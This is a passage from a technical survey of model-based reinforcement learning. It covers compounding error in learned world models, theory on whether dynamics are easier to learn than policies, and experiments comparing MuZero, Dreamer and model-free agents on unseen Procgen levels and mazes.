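The first column describes systems like a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, where friction and the slope bring different starting points together, and the last describes systems like a pencil balanced on its tip. When K is below 1, the error never exceeds Δ/(1 − K), here 10 millimetres, however long the rollout. When K is above 1, halving the one-step error extends the useful rollout by only a few steps (about four at K = 1.2).

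K in this bound is the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants, so a smoother model can have a better guarantee. But if the real system pulls nearby states apart, a model forced to be too smooth will make larger one-step errors.

A small error in distance is harmless only if it has little effect on the value. An error of a centimetre hardly matters in the middle of a table, but at the edge it can be the difference between a cup staying up and falling. Jiang suggests that this explains much of learned models' bad reputation. Many of them make a single prediction and train on its squared distance from the real next state, which doesn't make the total-variation error small. They can succeed when values change smoothly with distance, but can fail otherwise. On this account, failures that appear during a rollout often come from the one-step loss.

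### Short rollouts from real states

If a policy changes a little between rounds of data collection, how far can an agent trust its model? Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a bound for this case:

η ≥ η̂ − 2γR_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4R_max ε_π/(1 − γ)

Here η is the new policy's real return and η̂ is its return in the model. The model's average error on the old policy's states is ε_m, and ε_π is the largest total-variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. If the new policy improves its return in the model by more than the two penalties, its real return must improve too.

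Even if the model has no error on the old policy's data, the penalties for a new policy with ε_π = 0.01 add up to 400 R_max at γ = 0.99, four times the largest possible return. The penalties are this large because the bound has to allow for the worst model behaviour in the few cases where the policies differ.

Janner and colleagues then considered branched rollouts, which start from a state that the agent really visited and run for only k steps in the model. With some rearrangement, the penalty becomes

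2R_max [ γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + 2ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ) ]

The first term falls as k grows because the new policy controls more of the trajectory, while the last term rises because the model also controls more of it. Each additional step reduces the first term by at most ε_π/(1 − γ) but increases the last by at least twice that amount. Taken literally, the bound is therefore best at k = 0, which means not using the model.

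This conclusion rests on the assumption that the model generalizes as badly as possible to the new policy. To check it, Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data and measured their errors on the policies that came later in training. The error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly for models with more data. If ε_m′ is the error measured under the new policy, the penalty is only

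2R_max [ γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m′/(1 − γ) ]

For example, with γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.002 and ε_m′ = 0.001, the bound falls from 40 R_max at k = 0 to about 34 R_max at k = 69. This justifies some use of rollouts when the model generalizes moderately well, though the guarantee remains weak.

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) generates many short rollouts from stored states and trains a policy on them with soft actor-critic, a model-free method. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic alone did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, though one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies than short ones, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

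These gains are in sample efficiency on the training task. The bound doesn't show that branching is more limited when the agent has to generalize. Stored states remain good starting points if only the reward changes, but in a level the agent has never entered, it can branch only from its current state. As in Dreamer, short rollouts also rely on a value estimate for most of the return, and that estimate may be wrong for separate reasons.

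Other methods vary the rollout length. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the planning horizon from an estimate of the accumulated model error from each state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) ends a rollout before it leaves the region where the model's uncertainty is low. Both require an estimate of the model's error, which may be poor in unfamiliar states.

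Replanning from the real state, as in model-predictive control, also discards accumulated error, but it takes more computation and does not reduce the errors within each candidate plan. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWorldModel on goals 100 steps away, with each plan carried out in full without new observations. Doubling the plan length from 50 to 100 steps lowered the success rate from 63 to 47 percent in a two-room environment and from 53 to 48 percent in a cube-moving task. Longer plans are also harder to search for, so compounding error may not account for the whole drop.

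### Training a model on its own mistakes

One-step training uses only real states as inputs, but during a rollout the model must predict from its own flawed outputs. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem in Shooter, a small game where the player fires at targets whose bullseyes move from side to side. The model receives one image at a time, so when a bullseye is in the centre, it can't predict which way the bullseye will move next. It predicts everything else perfectly. Even with the lowest possible one-step error, the model misplaced a bullseye during a rollout, which produced an image unlike any in training. The next prediction was worse, and within a few steps whole targets disappeared.

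To fix this, Talvitie ran the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trained the model to predict the game's real next image from the model's own flawed image. The model learns to return to a plausible screen after a mistake. When the bullseyes moved, this method led to good play, while standard training failed entirely.

The method did worse than standard training when bullseyes stood still and a perfect model was possible. When one model handled every step of the rollout, performance collapsed with long training rollouts, even though a perfect model was available. Teaching the model to correct a badly flawed image, for example by making a target appear from nowhere, could cause worse images in the next round. Talvitie avoided this feedback loop by using a separate model for each step, and found that a single model did better with shorter training rollouts.

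Chance events are a deeper obstacle because they can make training penalize a correct model. Suppose a coin lands heads in the environment but tails in a perfect model's rollout. Training then penalizes the model for predicting that the coin will stay tails. Jiang found a related flaw in a simplified version of MuZero's loss, which compares rewards along a rollout. In his example, chance leads to one of two states. Only the left action gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and only the right action does in the second. A wrong model that always predicts a third state, where either action gives a reward of 0.5, has an expected loss of 1/4, while the true model has 1/2. The wrong model also values the best policy at 0.5 instead of 1.

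### Predicting several steps at once

A model can predict the state several steps ahead directly, without predicting the states in between. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) uses a separate function for each h, which takes a state and a sequence of h actions and predicts the state h steps later, so no prediction becomes the input to another. These functions are harder to learn than a one-step model, since even four possible actions give 1,024 different five-step sequences.

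*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) applied this idea to LeWorldModel. Its network reads five action blocks and predicts the latent state after the first block, the first two, and so on, each time starting from the latent state of the real image. The loss averages the errors at all five horizons. The planner calls the model once per set of candidate plans instead of five times, which cut total planning time in their tests from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds. Average success on four tasks rose from 81.2 to 85.7 percent over seven random seeds.

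Gao and Xu also measured prediction error over 50 environment steps by joining two five-block predictions. Their model's error was lower than LeWorldModel's at every measured step in all four tasks, and it grew more slowly. Each model has its own latent space, so the comparison is approximate. A version of LeWorldModel that predicted only the result of a 25-action sequence succeeded 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent for the original on the same seed.

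### Constraining how errors spread

Zhang and colleagues kept the step-by-step rollout and restricted the form of the transition. In their model, SALT (State-Affine Latent Transition), the next latent state is

zₜ₊₁ = A(aₜ) zₜ + b(aₜ)

The matrix A and the vector b depend on the action but not on the state. An error δ in the latent state therefore becomes A(aₜ)δ at the next step, plus any new error the model makes. For a given plan, the product of these matrices shows how much an early error will grow, without running the rollout. The encoder has to account for any more complicated dependence on the state.

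A model with lower one-step error can be worse for planning. SALT's one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times LeWorldModel's, but it had a higher average planning success rate (92.7 percent, compared with 82.7 percent). On a block-pushing task, SALT's rollout error started higher than LeWorldModel's but was lower after the fourth step. Over 20 steps, SALT's error grew by a factor of 6.3, while LeWorldModel's grew by a factor of 12.8.

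Slower error growth explains only part of the difference in success. On the cube-moving task, the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the range, but success rose from 67.3 to 94.0 percent. On block-pushing, where SALT's error clearly grew more slowly, success hardly changed (88.0 against 87.3 percent). Errors along recorded actions may differ from errors along the actions a planner chooses.

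Both 2026 teams also trained LeWorldModel's original predictor on its own multi-step rollouts. Its average success rate fell from 85.8 to 79.0 percent in Gao and Xu's test and from 82.7 to 77.8 percent in Zhang and colleagues' test. The same kind of training raised SALT's average from 84.4 to 92.7 percent, so whether multi-step training helps depends on the model. All these tests used the environments that supplied the training data, so they show better planning only in familiar environments.

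The measurements also show that compounding a worst-case growth factor can greatly overestimate how much errors grow. On the block-pushing task, a single SALT step could stretch an error by a factor of about 2.6 in the worst direction, which would compound to about 250 million over 20 steps. The measured worst case over 20 steps was a factor of 11.3, because successive steps don't all stretch errors in the same direction.

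### Errors that begin in the encoder

A rollout can also start from an inaccurate latent state if the encoder represents the first image inaccurately. In *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, Fang, Du and colleagues (2025) analysed such errors in Dreamer-like models by treating the latent state as a quantity that changes continuously under random noise. They found that small errors with no systematic direction add a term to the expected training loss. When the loss is convex, this term penalizes sharply curved minima, which can act as regularization by discouraging solutions that depend on exact inputs. Errors with a systematic direction add a bias that can cancel this benefit.

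The benefit depends on the errors being small. Fang and colleagues added strong noise with no systematic direction to the encoder of an agent learning to control a simulated walker, and the agent scored only 43 points after 600,000 steps.

Their bound on how far a rollout drifts from an error-free one depends exponentially on the size of the model's Jacobian, the matrix that measures how sensitive each output is to each input. The Jacobian's size plays much the same role as K, so they added a penalty on it to the training loss. With the penalty, the agent in the noisy-encoder test scored 966 points.

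They also tested zero-shot transfer to new dynamics by changing gravity after training. When gravity fell from 9.8 to 2, the walker scored 679 points with the penalty and 381 without it, and a four-legged robot scored 401 with it and 329 without. But at a gravity of 6, the four-legged robot did worse with the penalty, scoring 753 points instead of 875. The penalty can make the agent more tolerant of the mismatch but doesn't correct it, because the less sensitive model still predicts motion under the old gravity.

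## Theory of whether dynamics are easier to learn than policies

The bounds on compounding error take the one-step error as given, but in an unfamiliar situation that error depends on how well the agent has learned the dynamics. One argument for models is that dynamics are easier to learn than good behaviour. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page and hold in every position, but no short rule is known for finding the best move. The best move can also change if a single pawn is on a different square.

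The argument that dynamics are easier to learn than policies combines three claims: a network of moderate size can express the dynamics but not the best policy, the dynamics take fewer examples to learn, and a learned dynamics model stays correct outside its training data. Each claim needs its own support. For example, a network may be able to represent a function that training never finds from the available data.

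### A simple rule with a complicated best policy

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment where the gap in representation is extreme. The state s is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. With H = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, the dynamics are

f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1

f(s, 1) = (2s + 2⁻ᴴ) mod 1

where "mod 1" drops the whole-number part. Plotted against s, each function consists of at most three straight pieces. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever s is at least 1/2, and action 1 costs 2(γᴴ⁻¹ − γᴴ).

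The construction is easiest to follow with s written in binary. Doubling s shifts its digits one place to the left, and mod 1 drops the digit that crosses the point. Action 1 also adds a 1 in place H of the new state. The reward is the first digit of s, minus a penalty for action 1. For example, suppose γ = 0.75, so that H = 4, and s = 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. The extra 1 reaches the first place three steps after that, and the reward it brings has a present value of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, which exceeds the penalty of about 0.21. If the fifth digit of s had been 1, the shift alone would have put a 1 in the fourth place. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0.

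For H = 4, that digit changes every 1/32 between 0 and 1, so the policy has 32 pieces. In general it has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is more than two million at γ = 0.95, although the dynamics still have at most three pieces per action. The optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each action in each state, is a fractal.

A network of rectified linear units computes a piecewise linear function, and with one hidden layer of d units it has at most d + 1 pieces. Dong and colleagues proved that the number of pieces a policy needs to achieve even 92 percent of the best return grows exponentially with H. No network with a fixed number of layers and a width polynomial in H can have that many. Deeper networks can, but one that Dong and colleagues designed for this purpose was hard to train even on a toy problem.

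Planning allows a much simpler Q-function but takes more computation at decision time. If a planner searches k steps ahead with the true dynamics and uses a Q-function for the rest, a Q-function with 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces is enough for the best return. Each extra step of search halves that number but doubles the number of action sequences to compare.

To see whether such environments are rare, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 at random, with a horizon of 10 and dynamics of at most four pieces. The optimal policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6 percent of them. With a second generator designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7 percent of the optimal policies had more than 1,000 pieces.

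Dong and colleagues then trained several agents in one random environment whose optimal policy has 765 pieces. DQN, a model-free method that learns a Q-function, fell short of the best return even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. MBPO and a similar method, SLBO, also rely on a trained network to choose actions, and they fell short too. Their planner, BOOTS, takes an existing Q-function, fits a dynamics model to the same data and searches a few steps ahead at test time. DQN with BOOTS came close to the best return using three steps of search.

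DQN may have failed here partly because training did not find a suitable Q-function that the network could represent. A layer of 16,384 units can express one whose preferred action changes 765 times.

On Humanoid, a simulated walking task with a human-shaped body, four steps of BOOTS planning clearly improved both a model-free and a model-based agent, but planning helped little on simpler tasks. On a further set of robot tasks, BOOTS sped up learning but made no difference once the model-free agent had enough data. Dong and colleagues found no realistic environment where a sufficiently large network could not represent the optimal Q-function, so the exponential gap has so far been shown only in constructed examples.

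Counting linear pieces is also a narrow measure of complexity. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) instead measured the computation required. In one of their environments, the agent sees a logical formula and sets its variables one at a time. It earns 1 if the final assignment makes the formula true, or 0.5 if it gives up at the first step. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute the dynamics and rewards. But choosing the best first action requires determining whether any assignment makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem and so probably has no efficient general solution. A planner with a perfect model has to solve the same problem, so simple dynamics do not guarantee that good decisions take little computation.

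### When the policy is the simple part

An agent on an anchored boat might earn a point for every step at which it leaves the anchor down. Its best policy is to take the same action whatever its camera shows. A model that predicts the next image has to learn how waves move, which takes far more data and network capacity than learning the policy and doesn't increase the return. A value-equivalent model could leave out the waves. Dong and colleagues describe the general case, in which some parts of the state are arbitrarily hard to predict but the reward depends only on the others.

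A policy and a value function for the same task can differ greatly in complexity. Feng and Zhong give an example in which the agent works out the gates of a logic circuit one by one and earns a reward if the output is 1. The dynamics and the best policy are both simple, but the value of the starting state depends on the circuit's final output. Under standard complexity assumptions, a network with a fixed number of layers and a width polynomial in the circuit's size cannot compute that output in general.

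Whether the dynamics or the policy is easier to learn therefore depends on how much of the dynamics matters to the task and how many tasks the agent will face. On the five-by-five board, the transition table has 100 entries and a policy has 25, so for a single goal the policy is smaller. If any of the 25 cells may be the goal, separate policies need 625 entries, while the transition table still has 100 because the transitions don't depend on the goal. A network that takes the goal as an input can narrow this gap by sharing structure between policies.

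### How much data each approach needs

The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, allows a precise comparison of data requirements. The next state is

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

where the state x has n components, the action u has d, w is random noise, and A and B are unknown matrices. The agent tries to keep a quadratic cost low. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, first compared two ways of estimating the value function of a fixed policy. The model-based method fits the dynamics by least squares and calculates the value function from them. The model-free method fits the value function directly to the observed costs. For one family of systems, the expected squared error after T steps is at most proportional to n²/T with a model and at least proportional to n³/T without one. With 50 state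 components, the model-free method therefore needs roughly 50 times as much data, up to a constant factor.

Tu and Recht studied the problem of finding a good policy in a special case where actions carry no penalty and can cancel the predictable part of the next state. After N trajectories, the model-based method's excess cost is of order nd/N, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The excess cost of policy gradient, a standard model-free method, is at least of order nd²/N, even if the method is given the exact advantage function, which measures how much better each action is than the policy's average. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap in this setting to the fact that each transition provides a vector of information about the dynamics but only one number about the value.

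These results compare particular algorithms when data is plentiful and the model already has the right form. With lookup tables, the advantage mostly disappears. Tu and Recht report that the best bounds known at the time for model-based and model-free methods scaled the same way with the number of states and actions, and differed only in how they scaled with the horizon.

The gap can also be exponential. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studies environments where the agent acts on rich observations and has to explore to find the reward. In the paper's hard cases, the state consists of many variables, each depending on only one variable from the previous step. A model-based algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in these cases after a number of trajectories that is polynomial in the horizon H. Any model-free algorithm that uses fewer than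 on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories risks ending up with a policy whose return falls short of the best by at least half the maximum possible return.

This result relies on a restrictive definition of "model-free", under which the algorithm has no access to the state itself, only to the numbers that a fixed set of candidate value functions and policies assign to it. In the lower bound, this set contains only functions that are optimal for some candidate model. Sun and colleagues show that a richer set can reveal the state and so avoid the bound. Dong and colleagues object that the definition hardly fits deep reinforcement learning, where networks can express far more functions than those candidates, and that the result depends heavily on sparse rewards. The model-based algorithm also benefits from the assumption that its candidate models include the true one, which is stronger than assuming that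 the candidate value functions include the true value function.

None of these theorems covers extrapolation. Suppose the training data for f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1 contains only states below 1/2. In that range the function is the line 2s, which a tiny network can represent and learn from a few examples. But a network that continues the line will predict 1.5 at s = 0.75, where the true next state is 0.5. The true rule is simple and holds everywhere, but that helps only if training produces it rather than another rule that fits the same data.

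### Recovering a model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, the policy of an agent that can handle many goals must contain enough information to reconstruct a world model. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, takes a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a state or taking an action, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

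To estimate the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, both of which involve trying a in s N times. It can start with one specified action and then reach s′ on at most k of the tries, or start with a different action and reach s′ on more than k.
2. Observe the agent's first action, which shows which option it has chosen.
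3. Raise k from 0 until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". The estimate of p is the value of k at the switch, divided by N.

Suppose a step north succeeds with probability 0.8 and N is 10. The chance of more than seven successes is 0.68, and the chance of more than eight is 0.38. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 8, which gives an estimate of exactly 0.8. An agent with δ = 0.5 may still choose "more than eight", because 0.38 is over half of 0.62, the probability of the better option, "eight or fewer". It could switch at 8 or 9, which gives an estimate of 0.8 or 0.9.

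In general, the error in the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try adds two subgoals and the first action adds one, so N tries require n = 2N + 1 subgoals. In the example with δ = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.18 for 10 tries and 0.06 for 100. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it can handle long enough goals. The relative error may still be large for rare transitions.

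Short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state, are an exception. Their best policy depends on which action is most likely to succeed, but not on how likely it is to succeed. Such an agent would behave the same way whether its two actions succeeded with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover the transition probabilities from such a policy, even roughly.

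They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of the state. The extension also shows that the goals require little skill, because they have no deadline. After the first action, the agent can wander at random until it happens to reach s and try a, so only the first choice requires knowledge of p. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered, and does fail if goals refer to what the agent observes instead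 of the actual state.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem supports this only in the sense that a general agent must have information about the dynamics. It does not show that the agent needs a separate model or training on prediction, or that it uses the information to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent succeeds on many goals and derives a model from that success, so it does not show that learning a model first leads to better generalization.

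The theorem covers new goals in a fixed environment. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than this. The transition probabilities may not determine which of two linked variables influences the other, and an agent needs to know the direction of influence if something outside the system changes one of them.

### Planning inside a model-free agent

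In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside a trained network. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid and can get a box permanently stuck. The agent is a recurrent network with no explicit world model, and it makes three passes of internal computation before each move.

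Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted from which direction the agent would next enter it, and another predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Both were far more accurate than probes that saw only the board. Across the grid, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes replaced a route that was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately as the wait went on.

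To test whether the routes affect behaviour, they altered the activations to mark a short route as unused and point the agent toward a longer one. The agent took the longer path in 90 to 99 percent of test levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 percent when the alteration used random directions. The same method changed a box's route in 56 to 81 percent of levels, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random directions.

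This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. Bush and colleagues also show examples of the network planning on boards unlike those in training, with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear. However, the network's internal grid matches the layout of the board, which may make this kind of planning unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning with another architecture and in another game, but it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

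"Model-free" therefore describes how an agent is designed and trained, and its network may still contain knowledge of the dynamics. Experiments that compare model-based with model-free agents compare two ways of acquiring and using that knowledge. In practice, an explicit dynamics model can predict the result of an arbitrary move, while the probes in the Sokoban agent show what it plans to do but do not provide such predictions. The agent also has no input for a new goal, so it would presumably need more training if the reward changed.

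## Experiments comparing model-based and model-free agents on unseen levels and layouts

The cleanest way to measure what a model contributes is to train two agents that differ only in whether they use one. This is hard to arrange because model-based and model-free agents usually also differ in their networks, exploration and use of past data. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) came fairly close by comparing MuZero with a Q-learning agent that had the same code base, network architecture and method of replaying past experience. The agents trained on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, at the hard setting, for 30 million frames per game, then played levels they had never seen.

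### From Q-learning to MuZero in steps

The Q-learning agent trained its estimate of each action's return toward a target made of five observed rewards and its own estimate of what comes after them:

target = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ⁴rₜ₊₄ + γ⁵ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₅, a)

Anand and colleagues started with a model-free agent that took the action with the highest Q-estimate, apart from occasional random actions for exploration, and did no search. They then added a five-step value-equivalent model like MuZero's, but only as a training signal, so the agent still chose its actions from its Q-estimates. MuZero also searches its model, both to choose actions and to compute targets for learning.

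They also tested three self-supervised losses, which train the model on the agent's own observations as well as on rewards and values. The reconstruction loss trains the model to reconstruct images, as in Dreamer. The contrastive loss trains it to distinguish the encoding of the true future image from those of unrelated images. The self-predictive loss, like that of the goal-image planners, compares the predicted latent state only with the encoding of the true future image.

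The table gives the average score over the 16 games, on a scale where 0 is each game's reference minimum and 1 is its reference maximum. Each entry is a median over three or five random seeds.

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Q-learning with model as training signal | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Q-learning with model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
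| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

On unseen levels, using the model as a training signal raised the score by 0.09, and switching to MuZero added 0.05. The self-predictive loss added 0.14, as much as the other two changes combined. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the networks learned to predict, rather than from planning. Q-learning with a model and reconstruction scored slightly higher than plain MuZero, and switching from that Q-learning agent to MuZero with reconstruction added only 0.03. The smaller differences are uncertain because individual runs of MuZero with reconstruction ranged from 0.54 to 0.75.

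Moving from Q-learning with a model to MuZero raised the score by 0.12 on training levels but by only 0.05 on unseen ones, which widened the generalization gap. Adding the self-predictive loss narrowed the gap, raising the score by 0.07 on training levels and 0.14 on unseen ones. Anand and colleagues also compared agents at equal training scores and found that the self-supervised ones generally did better on new levels, so their advantage doesn't come only from learning the training levels better.

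### How well the controls isolate the model

Without a matched baseline, the model's contribution to MuZero's score could be overstated. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard model-free method, scored 0.22 on unseen levels after 200 million frames, 0.28 below MuZero. The Q-learning agent, which is the matched baseline, scored halfway between the two. The best earlier method in the comparison, which was also model-free and designed for new levels, scored 0.485, though, like PPO, it was trained on 200 million frames.

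Even the Q-learning baseline was not entirely without a model. To match MuZero's architecture, Anand and colleagues split each Q-estimate into two parts:

Q(s, a) = r̂ + γV(s′)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, and s′ is the next latent state, predicted by a dynamics function trained over a single step. The gain of 0.09 therefore comes from training that function over five steps instead of one. A baseline with no dynamics function might have done worse.

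The change from Q-learning with a model to MuZero also altered several things at once, and the 0.05 is their combined effect. MuZero searches both when it acts in the test and during training, and searching during training changes the experience it collects. The search also supplies targets for a policy network, which the Q-learning agent doesn't have.

Results on individual games varied far more than the averages suggest. In Chaser, a maze game with enemies, Q-learning scored 0.17 on unseen levels, Q-learning with a model 0.68, plain MuZero 0.24, and MuZero with the self-predictive loss 0.89. This fits Anand and colleagues' explanation that planning with a poor model can hurt performance. In Fruitbot, MuZero scored 0.31 and plain Q-learning 0.69. MuZero also did worse on Fruitbot's training levels, so poor generalization wasn't its only problem. Self-supervision could also hurt performance.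 In Dodgeball, the contrastive loss lowered MuZero's score from 0.77 to 0.29.

To see what the models had learned, Anand and colleagues trained decoders to turn MuZero's latent states back into images. In Chaser, plain MuZero's latent state encoded the character's precise position at the current step, but its predictions of later steps lost it. Adding the reconstruction loss preserved the position for several predicted steps. This is a practical problem for value-equivalent models, because the task requires the character's position but rewards and values alone apparently gave too weak a signal for the network to learn to track it.

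However, better predictions did not always improve scores. Reconstruction raised MuZero's score on new levels of Climber from 0.42 to 0.76 but left its median on Chaser at 0.24.

In Maze, the game most like the board with rearranged walls, MuZero scored 0.58 on training levels and −0.25 on unseen ones, below the reference minimum. All seven agents in the table fell below that minimum on unseen mazes. A learned model and search were not enough to navigate new mazes of this kind.

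### More levels, with or without a model

Anand and colleagues also varied the number of training levels:

| Training levels | MuZero, training score | MuZero, unseen levels | With contrastive loss | With reconstruction | With self-predictive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
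| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The last three columns are also scores on unseen levels. Plain MuZero's training score hardly changed, but its score on unseen levels rose from 0.07 to 0.68. Increasing the number of training levels from 10 to 500 accounted for 0.43 of that rise, more than the difference between Q-learning and the best agent at 500 levels.

Self-supervision made little difference with 10 levels, where even the best agent scored only 0.13. With 100 levels, the contrastive loss improved context efficiency, bringing MuZero to 0.46, close to what plain MuZero achieved with 500. It also improved sample efficiency, since with 500 levels the agent with the contrastive loss matched plain MuZero's final score after a third of the frames.

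Most of the results for 10, 100 and unlimited levels come from a single run. Anand and colleagues also report this series only for MuZero agents, so it cannot show whether a model-based agent needs fewer levels than a model-free one.

Hafner and colleagues tested the third version of Dreamer on Procgen with unlimited levels. After 50 million steps, Dreamer had a normalized score of 66.0 percent. Among model-free methods, PPG (phasic policy gradient), which had been tuned for these games, scored 64.9 percent, and PPO scored 42.8 percent. Dreamer outscored PPG in Plunder (23.8 points to 13.4) but scored lower in Fruitbot (11.0 to 24.3).

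Since new levels kept appearing throughout training, this mainly tested how well the agents learned a wide range of levels in a fixed number of steps, not how well they transferred from a small set. Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer only once per game and did not compare its 200-million-parameter network with a model-free agent of the same design. On the same scale, MuZero with reconstruction scored 93 percent on unlimited levels after only 30 million frames, which suggests that two model-based agents can also differ greatly.

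### Searching with the real rules of the game

MuZero's overall score on new levels does not show how much of its performance comes from search at test time. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, separated the uses of search by switching them on one at a time. The experiments covered eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a nine-by-nine board and simulated control problems. Scores were scaled so that an untrained policy received 0 and full MuZero received 100.

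An agent that looked only one step ahead when learning and never searched when acting had a median score of 47 percent. Searching deeper only to compute the learning targets raised the score to 68.5 percent, and searching deeper only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7 percent. An agent that did both reached 90.3 percent, even though it followed its policy network without searching during the test. On most tasks, MuZero's search therefore mattered mainly for training a good policy. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a double pendulum, where the agent kept only 56 and 33 percent of full performance, respectively, without search during the test.

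Hamrick and colleagues studied new layouts in Minipacman, a small maze game with ghosts. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, with 10 simulations per move, and then changed only the amount of search at test time. The trained networks stayed the same, so any change in score came from planning. Some test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, and others had a hand-made layout modelled on Ms. Pacman.

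With the learned model, more search raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, then scores dropped sharply. Hamrick and colleagues next replaced the learned model with the game's own simulator, so the search used the correct rules. Scores improved more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But they levelled off far below the scores of agents trained directly on the test mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

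The simulator is in effect a perfect model, but the search still relied on a value function and policy prior learned from at most 100 mazes.

Another test points to errors in the value function. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and pick the best according to the value function. This agent did much worse than one that just followed its policy, even when it searched with the real simulator. The value function had probably learned little about the results of moves the policy seldom made. The policy prior normally hides such errors by steering the search away from those moves.

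Hamrick and colleagues question how much models help generalization. They argue that even with an accurate model, planning will suffer in a new situation if the policy and value function fail there, and that if both work, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model to generalize. They suggest that networks whose structure reflects the environment may matter as much as better models, or more.

In *Equivariant MuZero*, Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023) used networks that are equivariant to rotation, meaning that rotating a network's input rotates its output in the same way. For example, if a board is turned 90 degrees clockwise, the agent's choice of "north" becomes "east". They proved that if all of MuZero's networks are equivariant, so is its whole procedure for choosing actions, including the tree search.

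"Equivariant MuZero" trained an agent on a set of mazes in Minipacman and Chaser and tested it on rotated versions it had not seen. The equivariant agent did better than ordinary MuZero, and some of the benefit remained when only some of its networks were strictly equivariant. A fully equivariant agent handles these rotations by construction, so the test mainly confirms the value of building in a symmetry the designer already knows. This idea is not specific to model-based agents, since a model-free network could have the same symmetry.

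### Planning through mazes without a value function

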